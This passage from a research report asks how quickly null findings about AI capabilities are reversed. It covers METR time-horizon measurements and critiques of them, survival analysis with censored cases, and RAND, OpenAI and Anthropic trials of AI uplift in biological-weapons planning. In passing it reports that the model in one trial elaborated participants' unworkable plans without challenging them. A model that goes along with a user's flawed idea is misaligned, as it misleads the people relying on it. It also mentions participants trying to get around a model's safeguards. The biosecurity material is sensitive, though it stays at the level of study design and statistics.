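| Contest proofs | 5% to 86% | 29–56 months | Under 11 months |
| Obfuscated planning puzzles | Under 5% to 53% | At least 18–36 months | 51 days |
| Larger planning puzzles | 24% to 47% | 6–12 months | 11 months |
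| Freelance projects | 2.5% to 15.8% | 12–23 months | About 8 months |

Models gained the capability sooner than predicted in three of the four cases, twice by a wide margin, though these well-known reversals probably overstate how quickly reversals usually happen. The formula also assumes steady growth, which doesn't fit the obfuscated puzzles. A forecaster could have used the average rate of progress to predict a reversal within a few years, but not the sudden jump when reasoning models arrived.

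### What the measurements leave uncertain

Long tasks are the weakest part of METR's data. In the January 2026 suite, 31 tasks took eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. In a March post on its statistical choices, METR (2026) calculates that about 20% of such estimates are off by more than a factor of four. Long tasks whose estimates are too high will tend to inflate the horizons of the best models.

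Task suites also run out of hard tasks, as other benchmarks do. Lee reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had too few tasks that the model could not do. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the latest rate. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable. AISI had only six cyber tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

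AISI could calculate horizons for its newest models only by limiting them to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Without the limit, their success rates on the cyber tasks were too high to calculate a horizon. By comparison, AISI's simulated company networks allow up to 100 million tokens. The limit makes models comparable but understates what they can do. Recent models benefit most from larger budgets, so the limit probably also makes the doubling time look longer than it is.

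The formula fails where longer tasks are not much harder. On a test of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on clips of under two minutes and 67.4% on those of 30 to 60 minutes. This implies a slope of roughly 0.14, so the formula gives 21 doublings to go from 5% to 50%. That number is meaningless, because a video's length is a poor predictor of how hard a question about it is. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models have slopes below 0.25 on it. METR also found that the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, and it cannot explain why.

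Task length can be a poor guide to difficulty even within METR's own suite. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models, estimating from the data how difficulty rises with the time humans need. Difficulty hardly changed between two and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour, so most of the doublings between them fell within the two-to-30-minute range. A doubling time estimated from that period may make progress on longer tasks look faster than it was.

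Their results do support using one slope for every model. METR's original method fits a separate slope for each model, and Opus 4.6's was unusually shallow, partly because the model sometimes failed very easy tasks. Both METR and Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared slope predicts results on unseen tasks better than separate slopes do.

### The case against the METR graph

Witkin's essay *Against the METR graph* (Transformer, January 2026) argues that the graph's flaws are too serious to fix. The tasks are unrealistic, and no model in METR's original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of them. About a third of the task families Witkin could identify have solutions online, which models may have seen in training. The human completion times come from a small number of people, recruited mostly through METR employees' contacts and paid by the hour, which rewards working slowly.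 When METR compared such contractors with engineers working on their own code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast.

Defenders of the graph usually answer that if every human time is too long by the same factor, the doubling time will still be right. Witkin replies that the errors are probably uneven, since an expert may save little time on a two-minute task and a lot on a ten-hour one. Correcting for this would shorten the times for long tasks by a larger factor than those for short tasks, so the horizon would grow more slowly.

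METR did not comment before the essay appeared. Its January post on limitations does not mention Witkin but discusses many of the same issues. METR agrees that the tasks are cleaner than real work and that individual horizons are imprecise, typically by a factor of two in either direction. It defends the trend by arguing that task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grow with length would not change the doubling time much. But it concedes that systematic errors in the longest tasks could distort the acceleration seen in 2025.

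Later evidence mostly favours METR on this point. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results after allowing for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people.

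Witkin's point about uneven errors matters even less for the waiting time. Suppose that whenever the listed length of a task doubles, the time an expert needs rises by only half a doubling. Measured in expert time, the horizon would take twice as long to double, as Witkin expects. But the success curve would also be twice as steep, because the same drop in success would happen over half as many doublings. These two changes cancel because the waiting time depends on *D* divided by *b*. They would not cancel exactly if the distortion varied along the scale, or if *D* and *b* came from different sets of tasks, as they do for the 3.6-month estimate. Still, the formula needs only how fast the odds of success on a fixed task rise, which researchers can measure without timing anyone.

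Leaked solutions are a more serious problem, because they raise newer models' success rates directly. METR checked for this effect by removing the tasks it had made public. Most horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the model is good at the kind of optimization problem they contain. If leaks explained the whole drop, they would account for about 0.7 doublings, or under three months of progress at the latest rate.

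The choice of tasks may bias the waiting time more than any of this, as it does for other benchmarks. In the January post, METR says it mostly builds tasks that models might manage within one or two years.

### A model working alone

These waits all measure the time until a model can do the whole task without help, so they do not predict uplift. METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work people can hand over to a model, partly because the remaining failures may take more effort to fix. Converting a horizon into a speed-up would require data on how long users spend writing requests, waiting and checking the answers.

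The two can move together. In the earlier example of a 60-minute task, AI saves the user no time until about 47% of its answers are right. At the latest growth rate, a model that starts at 5% reaches 47% in 17 months. Nine months later it reaches 80%, and the task then takes 35 minutes on average.

A model's own score can improve much more than the scores of people using it. The results of Goh and colleagues' trial of physicians implied that users adopted few of GPT-4's correct suggestions. If diagnosis followed METR's curve, the model's own score would take about nine months to rise from 92% to 98% at the latest growth rate. The physicians' score would rise by about a tenth of a percentage point unless they changed how they used the model.

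## How should lags be averaged when some nulls have not reversed?

The lags in the previous sections come mostly from null findings that have reversed. METR's finding on experienced developers and Hackenburg and Margetts' finding on tailored political messages have not, so their lags are censored, meaning we know only that they exceed the time observed so far. Leaving out such cases makes the average too short, because the longer a null lasts, the more likely it is that it won't have reversed when someone collects the data.

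Averaging only the nulls that have already reversed can greatly understate the lag. Suppose researchers have published nulls at a steady rate for the past 24 months, and that equal numbers of them reverse after 6, 18 and 30 months, for a true average of 18 months. So far, three-quarters of the 6-month nulls have reversed, along with a quarter of the 18-month nulls and none of the 30-month nulls. The average lag among these reversals is nine months, half the true figure.

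A growing field makes this worse, because more of its nulls are recent and only the quickest of those have had time to reverse. Epidemiologists face the same problem early in an outbreak, when people with long incubation periods don't have symptoms yet. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, cite an early 2020 estimate of COVID-19's mean incubation period that rose from 3.49 to 4.69 days after correction. The uncorrected figure would have supported a 10-day quarantine instead of a 14-day one. Research on the limitations of language models has grown quickly too, and Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, found that it made up more than 30% of language-model papers by 2025.

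### How survival analysis uses open cases

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a patient's death. In medical studies, many patients are still alive when the study ends. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the most common method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which breaks a long period into steps. For example, the chance that a null lasts 16 months is the chance that it lasts six months, multiplied by the chance that a null that has lasted six months also lasts to month 16. A null that has stood for only 12 months so far provides no data on month 16, but it did survive month 6, so the estimator counts it in the first step.

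The formula is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for each time, up to *t*, at which a null reversed. *S(t)* is the estimated share of nulls still standing after *t* months, *n* is the number standing and under observation just before each of those times, and *d* is the number that reverse at it.

In this invented example, five of eight nulls reversed, after 4, 6, 16, 23 and 27 months. The other three had not reversed when researchers last checked them, at 9, 12 and 24 months.

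| Month | Event | Nulls under observation just before | Factor | Estimated share still standing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Reversal | 8 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
| 6 | Reversal | 7 | 6/7 | 75.0% |
| 9 | Last check, still open | 6 | none | 75.0% |
| 12 | Last check, still open | 5 | none | 75.0% |
| 16 | Reversal | 4 | 3/4 | 56.3% |
| 23 | Reversal | 3 | 2/3 | 37.5% |
| 24 | Last check, still open | 2 | none | 37.5% |
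| 27 | Reversal | 1 | 0/1 | 0% |

The median lag is 23 months, the first time at which the estimated share of unreversed nulls is half or less. The median of the five reversals alone is 16 months. An open case doesn't change the estimate when it drops out, but it makes later reversals count for more. The reversal in month 4 lowers the estimate by 12.5 percentage points and the one in month 23 by almost 19, because only three nulls were left by then.

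Simpler ways of keeping all eight cases give worse answers. The median falls to 14 months if we assume the open nulls reversed on the day of their last check, even lower than if we had ignored them, and rises to 25 months if we assume they will never reverse.

Eight cases are far too few for a real estimate. Three common formulas for the median's 95% confidence interval give lower limits of 4, 6 and 16 months, and none gives an upper limit. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* (Zabor, Pennell and Patil, 2026) suggests cutting off a survival curve once fewer than about five patients remain. By that rule, the invented curve should stop at 12 months, well before its median.

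The method also assumes that open cases have the same prospects as the cases that stay under observation, which is doubtful for AI. The assumption is reasonable if a null is open only because data collection ended. But METR struggled to re-test its null partly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. That null is probably closer to reversal than an average one of the same age, so counting it as an ordinary open case would make the estimated lag too long.

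The other assumption is that early and late cases behave alike. Only a null published at least 27 months ago can show a 27-month lag, so the right-hand end of the curve describes old nulls and old models. If progress has sped up, as Epoch AI's data suggest it has in mathematics and programming, a curve that mixes early and late cases will overstate how long a new null is likely to last. An analyst could draw separate curves for nulls published before and after the first reasoning models, though each curve would have fewer cases.

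### When did the capability appear?

A publication lag runs between two known dates, but a model lag is less exact because the capability appeared somewhere between the last model that failed and the first that succeeded. Statisticians call this interval censoring.

In the invented data, suppose nobody tested a model between months 12 and 23 for the capability whose null reversed in month 23. The capability could have arrived at any time in those 11 months, so this single gap in testing means the median lag for all eight nulls could be anything from 16 to 23 months.

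Researchers often ignore interval censoring. *Regression methods for investigating risk factors of chronic kidney disease outcomes* reviewed 24 analyses with interval-censored events and found that none acknowledged the censoring. The date assigned to each event can change a study's conclusion. *Data-driven simulations to assess the impact of study imperfections in time-to-event analyses* describes data on benzodiazepines and cognitive impairment in which patients' visits were about three months apart. When the researchers dated each impairment to the midpoint between visits, recent use of the drugs was associated with a 47% higher rate of impairment, and the confidence interval excluded zero. When they used the later visit, the figure was 21% and the interval included zero.

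Charniga and colleagues advise against using midpoints and recommend methods that allow for every date in the interval. They also note that the starting date is often uncertain. AI studies have this problem when they name only a product such as "ChatGPT", which has run on many models. Only seven of the 40 evaluations that Iacono audited identified the exact version tested.

Testers could narrow an interval by going back and running the models released within it, but developers retire old models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models it names could no longer be queried that August.

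Nulls that have not reversed need different treatment on the two clocks. On the publication clock, a null counts as open up to the latest literature search that found no demonstration. On the model clock, it counts as open only up to the newest model that someone has tested and seen fail. Zabor and colleagues give a similar warning about cancer patients. The date a patient was last known to be alive is not the date they were last known to be free of cancer, because that requires a scan. If nobody re-tests a null for five years, its publication lag is more than five years, but its model lag could be anything above zero.

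### Which cases get into the record?

Survival analysis can correct for nulls that have not reversed only if they are on the list, and a list compiled from memory will include too few of them. If 40 of 100 nulls have reversed, and people remember 30 of those but only six of the other 60, then 83% of the remembered nulls will have reversed, compared with 40% of all nulls.

Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, faced this problem with a list of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, last updated in 2020. The half-life fitted to a Kaplan–Meier curve of their time to resolution was 117 years. Bergal notes that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the estimate too short. But especially hard conjectures may also be more famous, which would make it too long. We can't tell from the curve which effect is larger, because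 the forgotten conjectures aren't in the data.

Some reversals may also have nothing to do with progress in AI, because the original trial was too small to detect a benefit that already existed. If the hypothetical reversals in months 4 and 6 happened this way, the data would suggest that better models overturn a quarter of nulls within six months, although no better model had overturned any before month 16. Zabor and colleagues require that every patient be free of the event when follow-up starts. A null that was wrong from the beginning does not meet this condition, though it still matters to a policymaker who wants to know how long published nulls can be trusted.

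Publication habits distort the record further. Korevaar, van Es and colleagues (2016), in *Time to publication among completed diagnostic accuracy studies*, note that studies of medical treatments tend to be published sooner when their results are statistically significant. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. *Publication bias, time-lag bias, and place-of-publication bias in social intervention research* reports an average of 60.8 months from the start of a study to publication for significant findings and 69.6 months for the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. If AI nulls took that much longer to publish than demonstrations, publication lags would be about nine months shorter than model lags.

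Nobody knows how many AI nulls go unpublished. Researchers who try a new model on an old task and see it fail again may feel they have nothing to report, and the null will then look untested when it has held up. But a paper that says AI can't do something can attract plenty of readers, so nulls may not be at a disadvantage. Gringras and Salahshoor tested whether negative papers evaluate older or weaker models than positive ones. The models in negative papers scored 0.29 points higher on Epoch AI's capability index, with an interval from 0.79 higher to 0.20 lower. Published nulls therefore don't seem to rest on worse models than published successes.

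### Nulls that never reverse, and nulls that reverse together

Some nulls may be permanent, perhaps including the one on tailored political messages. Medical statisticians have a similar problem, since a cured patient and one who will relapse next year look the same today. *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* explains that the usual sign of a cured group is a survival curve that levels off above zero, provided the study has lasted long enough.

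The fewest cases remain at the end of the curve. *No cure for cure models* argues that this makes the end the hardest part to estimate, and that reading the distant future from it is wishful thinking. The invented curve reaches zero only because the last null reversed in month 27. If that null were still open, the curve would end at 37.5%, and we could not tell whether more than a third of nulls are permanent or the study was too short. It would be safer to report the share that reversed within one or two years and make no claim about the rest.

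Lags are also related to each other. When OpenAI released o1-preview, several nulls about planning and reasoning became doubtful at once, so counting each one separately would count a single advance several times. *Accurate and efficient P-values for rank-based independence tests with clustered data* warns that ignoring such clusters makes confidence intervals too narrow. As a rough guide, if 20 nulls come from four domains with five in each, and lags within a domain have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the mean lag is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times what it would be for independent cases, so the 20 nulls carry about as much information as seven independent ones.

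One remedy is a frailty model, which allows each cluster its own rate of reversal and estimates how much these rates vary. For AI, the cluster could be the domain or the AI model that caused the reversals. No statistical model can estimate this variation well from only four or five domains, so adding new kinds of task will often help more than adding more nulls from mathematics.

### Has anyone collected the right data?

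Nobody appears to have followed a collection of AI null findings from publication until they reverse. The closest studies each lack something essential. Gringras and Salahshoor catalogued 18,574 evaluations of language models but did not re-test any. Iacono found that only three of 40 evaluations had clearly been updated with a newer model, and says that the "half-lives" in the paper's title are a metaphor. Akhtar and colleagues included both saturated and unsaturated benchmarks, which avoids the worst of the memory problem, but they did not date the saturation.

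Medicine has a much closer template. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) took 100 reviews of medical treatments published between 1995 and 2005 and looked for later evidence that would change the reviews' conclusions. The predefined criteria included a change in statistical significance and a change of at least 50% in the size of an effect. Fifty-seven reviews met these criteria, and the other 43 stayed in the analysis as open cases. The median review lasted 5.5 years, but 15% were out of date within a year and 7% were already out of date when published. Those early failures matter more than the median to a regulator deciding how soon to repeat a test.

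### What a register of nulls would need

A sound register would enrol each null when it is published, before anyone could know whether it would be reversed. Enrolling studies when researchers register their plans would be better, because the register would then include studies that are never published. Each entry would include the null's confidence interval so analysts could identify trials that were too small.

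The people running the register would also have to fix the reversal criterion at enrolment. It should name the task, the measure, the kind of user and the size of effect that a later study must find. Otherwise, they would have to decide case by case whether, for example, an agent's success reverses a null about people using chatbots, and they would already know which answer would be more interesting to report.

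To run both clocks, the register would record the exact model version, its release date, the dates of testing and the date of publication. It would also need regular re-tests, because a null that nobody re-tests adds no information to the model clock. Iacono suggests choosing in advance a small set of cases to test on later models and a date or event that triggers the next review. Each re-test should include the original model while it is still available, to show whether a better result came from the new model or from better testing. The register would keep both the last failure and the first success, and if researchers stopped following up a null, it would include the reason.

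Existing projects show how to maintain such a list. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) reviews its list of AI agent failures weekly, never reuses an entry's number, and freezes a copy for each published analysis. A register of nulls would also have to keep its test questions private, so that developers did not accidentally train on them.

The register would have to be fairly large. If nulls have a constant chance of reversing each month and a median lag of 20 months, 50 observed reversals would give a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 26 months, while five would give 8 to 48 months. Seventy nulls followed for three years should produce about 50 reversals, but clusters like those in the example above would raise the number of nulls needed to about 210. Re-running that many benchmarks is affordable, but repeating even a few dozen trials with human participants probably isn't, so the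 register could follow most assisted nulls only on the publication clock.

Researchers could get a first estimate without waiting three years if, like the medical study, they drew past nulls at random from a list compiled without regard to what happened next. Kostikova and colleagues identified 14,648 papers on the limitations of language models, published between 2022 and early 2025. Many of these presumably concern problems such as bias rather than failed tasks, but a few hundred suitable ones would be enough. By December 2026, even the newest would have had more than a year and a half to reverse. Some model lags would be missing because models had been retired, but measuring the publication lags would take only a careful search of the later literature.

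## Have the early null findings on biological planning been reversed?

The best-known null findings in biology come from two studies that RAND and OpenAI published in January 2024. Both covered only in silico work (work done on a computer, such as planning and answering questions). Later studies have superseded them to different degrees. AI now clearly helps novices answer biology questions more accurately, and it probably helps people write better plans. But in the most recent detailed trials, from April 2026, every plan that people wrote with AI still had critical shortcomings.

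### What the two studies could have missed

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes RAND's red-team exercise, in which researchers played the attackers. Each of the twelve three-person teams received one of four fictional scenarios and had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours per person, to write an attack plan. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a language model from summer 2023. Four biology experts and four security experts scored each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9, and RAND combined their scores into a single measure of viability.

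The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the teams without one averaged 3.52. A gap of that size would arise by chance about 64% of the time. The twelve published scores imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Even a gain at the top of that interval would have raised the average plan only to 4.3, below the 7 needed to count as satisfactory.

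Mouton and colleagues say that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, and that detecting a difference as small as 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. The first figure slightly overstates the study's sensitivity. By the usual formulas, a true benefit of 1.0 would have reached significance only about half the time, and 80% power would have required a benefit of about 1.4.

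The models' safety training may also have limited the teams. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. Differences between teams seem to have mattered more than access to AI. RAND added two teams with little experience of biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last of 15. Both teams had a model and no similar team worked without one, so the exercise did not measure uplift for novices. Mouton and colleagues did not measure how far the task exceeded the abilities of the 2023 models, and they said it was an open question whether their finding would last.

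OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with more people and much shorter tasks. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly chose half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and most finished within about three hours. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which had involved AI.

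GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points. It saved no time. None of these gains was significant after the multiple-testing correction that Walsh questioned.

OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects. With 25 people in each group, an uncorrected test has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of about 0.7 standard deviations. If OpenAI corrected for all 50 combinations of measure, task and group, the same chance of detection would require a benefit of about 1.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant above 88% of the control group. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant without correction. If the footnote refers to the experts, their true gain could have been anywhere from roughly zero to 1.9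 points.

The experts' result is therefore barely a null finding, and OpenAI summarized the results as showing that GPT-4 gives at most a mild uplift. The students' result is harder to interpret because they used the ordinary GPT-4 and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. The experts had a special version that did not refuse, so their larger gain could have come from their expertise or from the missing refusals.

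### Accurate answers

Models improved quickly at answering biology questions on their own. The hardest well-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio released in April 2025. Each question asks which of several statements about a practical virology problem are true, often with an image, and an answer scores zero if it includes a false statement or omits a true one. Virologists answered questions in their own specialities and could use any resources except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1%, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that the leading reasoning model outscored 94% of the experts.

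Epoch AI found that models mostly scored below experts on multiple-choice biology tests in early 2023 and have since saturated most of these tests, though not the VCT. Anthropic called the VCT saturated in May 2025, but only in the sense that its models had passed the expert average. Models still scored differently on it in April 2026, when Anthropic reported 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview.

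The VCT cannot reverse either of the 2024 findings by itself, because it compares models with experts, while the 2024 studies compared people with and without AI. A model can score far above its users without helping them much, as the trial of physicians with GPT-4 showed.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026, provides the missing comparison. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on eight sets of biology tasks, for up to 13 hours on the longest, using either the internet alone or the internet and several leading models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers had the internet-only group avoid the AI summaries that appear above search results.

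Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, a roughly 3.4-fold increase. The headline figure of 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, so it slightly overstates the change. The interval corresponds to an accuracy of between 12% and 27% with AI. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, which put the assisted novices above the expert average.

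This clearly demonstrates that AI helps novices answer such questions. It also meets most of the conditions for reversing OpenAI's finding about students. Both studies scored accuracy and compared AI plus the internet with the internet alone, but the tasks differed, and the novices had less training in biology than OpenAI's students. A more serious weakness is that only ten people, all from outside science and engineering, answered the written questions, switching between conditions from task to task. The size of the gain may depend a good deal on who they were.

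Unlike OpenAI's experts, the novices used models with their usual safeguards. Even so, 89.6% of those with AI showed no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards. The reversal on accuracy therefore does not depend on access to an unrestricted model.

Of the eight task sets, only the one most like planning showed no benefit from AI. It was a long virology design task, on which novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. The researchers suspect that giving everyone the key scientific paper made the task too easy for the control group. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. This null result is therefore weak evidence, but the study's large gains came from other kinds of task and may not carry over to planning.

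### Better plans

The closest successor to RAND's exercise is a trial that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps. The control group averaged 25%, the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reported the Opus 4 result as a 2.53-fold uplift.

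Each group had only eight to ten people, and Anthropic reports the scores for the control and Opus 4 groups with a range of plus or minus 13 points, without saying what the range represents. If it is a standard deviation, and each group had nine people, the 38-point gain has a 95% interval from about 25 to 51. If it is a standard error, the interval just includes zero. A standard deviation seems the more natural reading for a trial that reports how participants scored, and in that case a gain this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

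Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents these results as an important update to a 2023 experiment with a similar design, and quotes RAND's report. The gain is large enough to count as one. RAND's scale spans eight points, so a gain of 38% of the scale would be about three points, nearly four times the largest benefit within RAND's interval.

However, the two trials are less alike than the phrase "similar design" suggests. Anthropic's participants had two days instead of seven weeks, so a tool that saves time would help them more. They were outside contractors and did not face refusals. Most importantly, RAND's assessors judged whether a whole operation was feasible, while Deloitte gave credit for getting steps right. Anthropic's trial probably reversed RAND's null finding on the quality of written plans, but it doesn't show that the plans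 had become viable.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a related trial whose participants had more expertise. Biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. The 12 who used Claude Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the six who had only the internet. These participants resemble OpenAI's experts, and they too used a model that did not refuse. This is good evidence that AI now improves experts' written work in biology, although writing one long protocol is a different task from OpenAI's five short ones.

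### What Anthropic decided in May 2025

Before the Opus 4 trial, Anthropic decided that an uplift of 2.8-fold or less would keep the risk acceptable and that one of fivefold or more would create significant additional risk. The measured uplift was 2.53-fold, within the acceptable range. Anthropic still released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make such weapons. In a statement that Epoch AI quotes, it called this step "precautionary and provisional" because it could not clearly rule the risk out.

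The statistics support that caution, because the trial was too small to show that the true uplift was below 2.8-fold. Even if the plus-or-minus figures are standard deviations, the reading that gives the narrowest interval, the uplift could have been from about 1.7-fold to 3.7-fold.

The upper threshold, a fivefold uplift, was impossible to reach with that control group. The blog post *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* points out that five times the control score of 25% is 125%, so no model, however capable, could have exceeded a fourfold uplift. A company that relied only on the fivefold threshold would have recorded a reassuring result every time. Fold increases are also hard to compare between studies, since a 38-point gain is a 2.5-fold increase from a base of 25% but less than a twofold increase from a base of 50%.

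Anthropic's other tests of Opus 4 had mixed results. Outside experts who questioned the model noted substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, compared with 18 for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A score of 27 would have caused concern. Anthropic considered that test unreliable because people had to grade the answers by hand.

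OpenAI was moving in the same direction. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025, 17 months after its own null finding, OpenAI expected some successors to o3 to reach the high-risk level for biology in its safety framework. Neither company was waiting for a clear demonstration of the capability, so the dates of their decisions do not mark a reversal of the null findings.

### Plans that would work

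Every participant in Anthropic's 2025 trial, including those who scored well, made what the company calls critical failures. Anthropic counted these more systematically in its 2026 protocol trial, defining 18 failures, any one of which would be enough to make the procedure fail. Participants made 4.3 on average with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. An earlier group using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than the group using the newer Opus 4.6, but it had four days instead of three to use its 16 hours. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and nobody produced a complete protocol. Five runs in which the model worked as an agent did little better, averaging 4.0 failures.

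A protocol with two critical failures is much better than one with seven, but neither would work. Suppose that each of the 18 failures is equally likely and independent of the others. If a protocol contains *f* of them on average, the chance that it contains none is

(1 − f/18)¹⁸

With 6.6 failures the chance is about 0.03%, and with 4.3 it is about 0.7%. It reaches 15% at 1.8 failures, the level Anthropic had set in advance as notable, and 50% at about 0.7. These percentages are only illustrative, because some people make far fewer mistakes than others. They show how plan quality can improve a great deal while almost no plan works, and they suggest that the share of viable plans could rise quickly once critical failures become rare.

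Anthropic also asked ten PhD-level biologists to use Mythos Preview to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic scenario. The graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed, and they considered the results consistent with those of earlier models. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated a participant's unworkable idea instead of challenging it. Specialists consistently produced largely feasible scenarios, so the task was possible. Separately, more than a dozen experts questioned the model and gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved them meaningful time, and none gave it the top rating.

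This is the strongest evidence against a full reversal, but it comes from very few people. None of the 12 users of Mythos Preview produced a complete protocol, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 22%. The participants also had only 16 hours, and a group with months could find and correct some of its mistakes. However, Anthropic stresses that there is a significant gap between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

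Anthropic's later statements express more concern than these results alone would suggest. In April 2026 the company found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds produce known weapons. By September, according to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, it was treating several models, including Mythos 5.1, as having that ability. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* warns that biology capabilities at Mythos Preview's level are advanced enough to be misused to create dangerous weapons. Like the decision of May 2025, these judgements about how to handle a model can rest on a risk that the company cannot rule out. The September review asks Anthropic to expand its trials with people and to commission independent assessments, which would be more useful than these judgements for dating a reversal.

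### How long the nulls lasted

The table measures publication lags from the end of January 2024 and model lags from June 2023, the date of the GPT-4 version that OpenAI tested. RAND's unnamed models were available that summer, so their model lags should be similar.

| Later result | What improved | Publication lag | Model lag | Main mismatch with the 2024 studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
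| VCT, April 2025 | Accuracy of models alone | About 15 months | At most 20 months | No human users |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Quality of plans | 16 months | At most 23 months | Less time, no safeguards, different scoring |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, February 2026 | Accuracy of novices | About 25 months | At most 22 months | Different questions, less trained users |
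| Anthropic, April 2026 | Quality of experts' protocols | About 26 months | At most 34 months | One procedure instead of a whole plan |
| None by April 2026 | Viable plans | More than 26 months | More than 34 months | Not applicable |

The nine-month difference between the publication lags for plan quality and novices' accuracy reflects publication timing much more than technical progress. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, about a month before Anthropic released Opus 4. Anthropic published its trial the day it released Opus 4, as developers often do with safety tests, while the novice study appeared about ten months after o3. The model lags of 22 and 23 months are a better guide to technical progress, and both fall within the one-to-three-year range of the digital hypothesis.

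Those model lags are upper limits because researchers ran few trials in between. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already given a 1.53-fold uplift on the grading scheme used for Opus 4, so some benefit had probably appeared by February 2025. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic, with a trial of this kind. The lag for experts' accuracy could even be zero, since GPT-4 may already have helped the biologists in OpenAI's study.

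The lag for viable plans is at least 34 months on the model clock, because users of Mythos Preview, the newest model in these trials, still failed to produce them. A later model may have since reversed the null finding.

Repeating RAND's exercise with current models would be the most direct test. Twelve teams of three working 80 hours each come to at most 2,880 hours, which is expensive but feasible for a large developer or a government. The original sample was too small to detect a subtle benefit, but the same size would be enough to detect a gain of three points on RAND's scale. Anthropic's 2025 result would amount to roughly that gain if better-written plans were also more viable.

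## Have the null findings in the wet lab been reversed?

No published trial appears to have reversed the null findings by early December 2026. The main one comes from a 2025 trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a wet lab, where people handle living cells and reagents. Access to AI did not detectably raise the share who completed the core tasks. A later analysis of the participants' chats found that the models often gave wrong advice, including on a step done entirely on a computer. This is a reason to expect newer models to help more, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with them.

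### A pilot with ten people

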